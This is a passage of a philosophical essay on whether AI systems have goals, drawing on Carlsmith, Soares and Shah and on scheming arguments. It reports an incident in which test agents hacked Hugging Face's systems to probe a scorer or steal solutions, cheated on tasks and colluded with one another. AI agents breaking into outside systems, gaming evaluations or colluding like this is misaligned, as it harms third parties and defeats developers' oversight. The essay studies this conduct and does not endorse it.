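In the comments on the essay, Carlsmith objected that goals sometimes explain behaviour fairly robustly. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both the goal and how the ticket will help him achieve it. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a thin sense. But he thinks they have goals in a stronger sense if, like people, they reason strategically about how to achieve goals that they explicitly represent.

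Carlsmith's example doesn't require a goal slot, because he could think "I want to go to New York" even if his wish to go there depended on many memories, habits and friendships. Replying to another critic, Belrose conceded that she and Pope hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems would be well described as having goals. Their attack on goal realism was a fallback, aimed at readers who still wanted to save the counting argument.

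People can pursue goals with determination even though their minds are messily organised. Carlsmith observes that we may grab a cookie as we pass the jar without having decided to, but we can also work out how to do a task we have never tried before. He places people somewhere between a clean system and a "sphex-ish" one, named after the digger wasp and its rigid routines, and points out that people still seek power and harm one another.

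Messiness may nevertheless make scheming less likely. A schemer behaves well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power, and it has to be ready to stop when good behaviour no longer serves that end. If training has made good behaviour a firm habit, the system may not be able to drop it easily. It may also be worse at pretending. Carlsmith imagines an animal lover who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. His compassion will probably make him less efficient than a colleague who enjoys the job. But these are reasons to doubt only that a system would scheme. It could still pursue an unwanted outcome openly, or without ever considering whether its developers would object.

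Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that we should worry about any sufficiently capable system that acts as though it wants things. In a 2023 essay, he said that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He expects systems that can complete long, difficult tasks to want things in this sense, because such tasks involve many unforeseen obstacles. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky took the same approach in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A chess program defends its pieces, exploits its opponent's mistakes and wins, whether or not the opponent thinks it really wants to win.

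Soares is right that this kind of behaviour is enough to justify concern. Someone who wanted to stop the woman from catching her train would have to allow for her persistence, whatever was in her brain. However, we can't tell from his definition which outcomes a system will pursue, or for how long. A persistent coding agent "wants" a working program in this sense, but it might want nothing else. Soares needs a further argument that training will produce systems with more far-reaching and harmful aims.

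Rohin Shah, who later worked on the *Goal Misgeneralization* study, pointed out another gap in 2018. A robot that constantly twitches is perfect at twitching, but this gives us no reason to expect it to stop someone from switching it off. Shah suggested that attributing a goal to an agent is useful when we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal. An interpreter who has only a record of past behaviour can't assume that such predictions will be accurate.

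This is a difficulty for Dennett as well as Soares, because a goal might neatly summarise what a system has done and then fail to predict what it does next. *Goal realism*, in Belrose and Pope's sense, would offer one solution, since a stored goal might continue to guide the system in new circumstances. But varied testing can also justify predictions. If the woman has found another way to the station ten times, each time after a different problem, we can reasonably expect her to cope with an eleventh.

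*Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes arguments about AI risk as predictions that a very capable system will behave differently, and disturbingly, after deployment than it did in training. Goals are offered as a reason to expect this change. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith is similarly concerned with whether good behaviour will carry over from situations where people can safely correct a system's mistakes to those where one mistake could be disastrous. A developer can investigate this without first deciding whether the system has a discrete internal representation of its goal.

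### Agents that wanted to know how they would be scored

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first reported that they did this to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A later investigation by researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

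The agents' situation made this motive plausible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and many agents had concluded that theirs were. They had already found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read a record of what they had done and fail them for cheating, so a stolen solution would have been of limited use. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't read those records, and the agents could have had perfect scores by handing in the answers they had.

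The investigators also had the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. They used AI systems to label every motive expressed in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
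| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI systems had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding or getting access to the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to see other attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them. They add that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

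The agents' behaviour is also evidence. One agent, which had organised much of the cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs used in the test. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents looked for a connection and found none, much as the woman stays at home once she learns that her meeting has moved online. This suggests that the agent cared about the break-in only as a means of passing the test.

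There are several reasons for caution. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. An agent's written reasoning may also misstate why it acted. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test what it would have done if, for example, told that nobody would read the record.

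The claim that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer means something different on each theory.

| Theory | What the claim means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Representations of finding out about the scorer did most to cause the agents to join | The agents would still have joined if researchers had suppressed those representations |
| Dispositions to act | The agents were disposed to do what they believed would tell them about the scorer | They would have carried on after learning that the attack couldn't tell them anything about it |
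| Interpretationism | This motive makes better sense of what they did than rival motives do | Another motive predicts their behaviour better |
| Goal reductionism | The motive is a useful label for a pattern in what they did and wrote | The pattern breaks down when researchers look at more agents or other situations |

Schwitzgebel would also ask about feelings. Some agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they discovered they could communicate with one another, but this is weak evidence that they were excited, because the model was trained on human writing.

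An interpretationist might look for a broader goal that explains the agents' interest in the scorer. Getting a passing score fits better than the goal suggested by a reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators. The reader thought the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. But the agents had been told to use one particular weakness in a program and that other approaches would fail. If they cared about doing what they had been told, they could have reported that the task was impossible.

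But some agents gave up their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. One had plenty of time left and hesitated before agreeing to end its run for an experiment. Perhaps its goal was for the group to find a way to pass, or perhaps it wanted to pass itself and thought it had already lost its chance. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often expressed a desire to help what they called the "collective". One researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they accepted one another's requests. The investigators didn't examine this.

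Despite these uncertainties, the agents clearly persisted in pursuing something that OpenAI didn't want. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They did show some restraint. One agent asked the others whether to email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulative. We can see that these agents were dangerous without finding a discrete representation of a goal inside the model. But to predict what they would do in a different test, we would need to know whether they cared about scores, one another or something else. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask which "motives" lie behind incidents like this and how training and deployment produced them.

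### Responsibility without intentions

Courts often have to decide what someone intended, because many crimes and some civil claims require a particular state of mind. If AI systems have no intentions, a company might escape liability by having a program do something that would be illegal for an employee to do on purpose.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a way around this in "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024). They think current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, and that the law should judge them by objective standards instead of looking for intentions. The law already does this with people. It may presume that someone intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what she did, ask whether she took as much care as a reasonable person would have, or hold her strictly liable, which means she has to pay for the harm however careful she was.

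Ayres and Balkin treat the program as something that acts on behalf of people, so the standards apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use it, and the program itself wouldn't pay anything. In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation have to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This rule exists so that people won't be too frightened of lawsuits to discuss public affairs. A program can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin compare a program that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person to a badly designed product that injures a customer. In copyright law, they would ask whether a company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk that its system would copy protected works, instead of judging each output separately.

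Philosophers who think that AI systems have intentions can accept most of this proposal. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has intentions, but the cyclist doesn't have to prove that the driver meant to hit him. Similarly, a court could ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions in testing its agents without deciding whether the agents wanted to understand the scorer, wanted to help one another or had no wants.

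Evidence about motives could still help the court decide which precautions were reasonable. If developers know that agents given impossible tasks tend to look for ways to cheat, they can foresee trouble when they assign such tasks to thousands of agents. The evidence matters even more to engineers trying to prevent another attack. If the agents joined mainly to get a passing score, removing the impossible tasks might help a great deal, but if they joined mainly because other agents asked them to, removing those tasks would leave the main cause in place.
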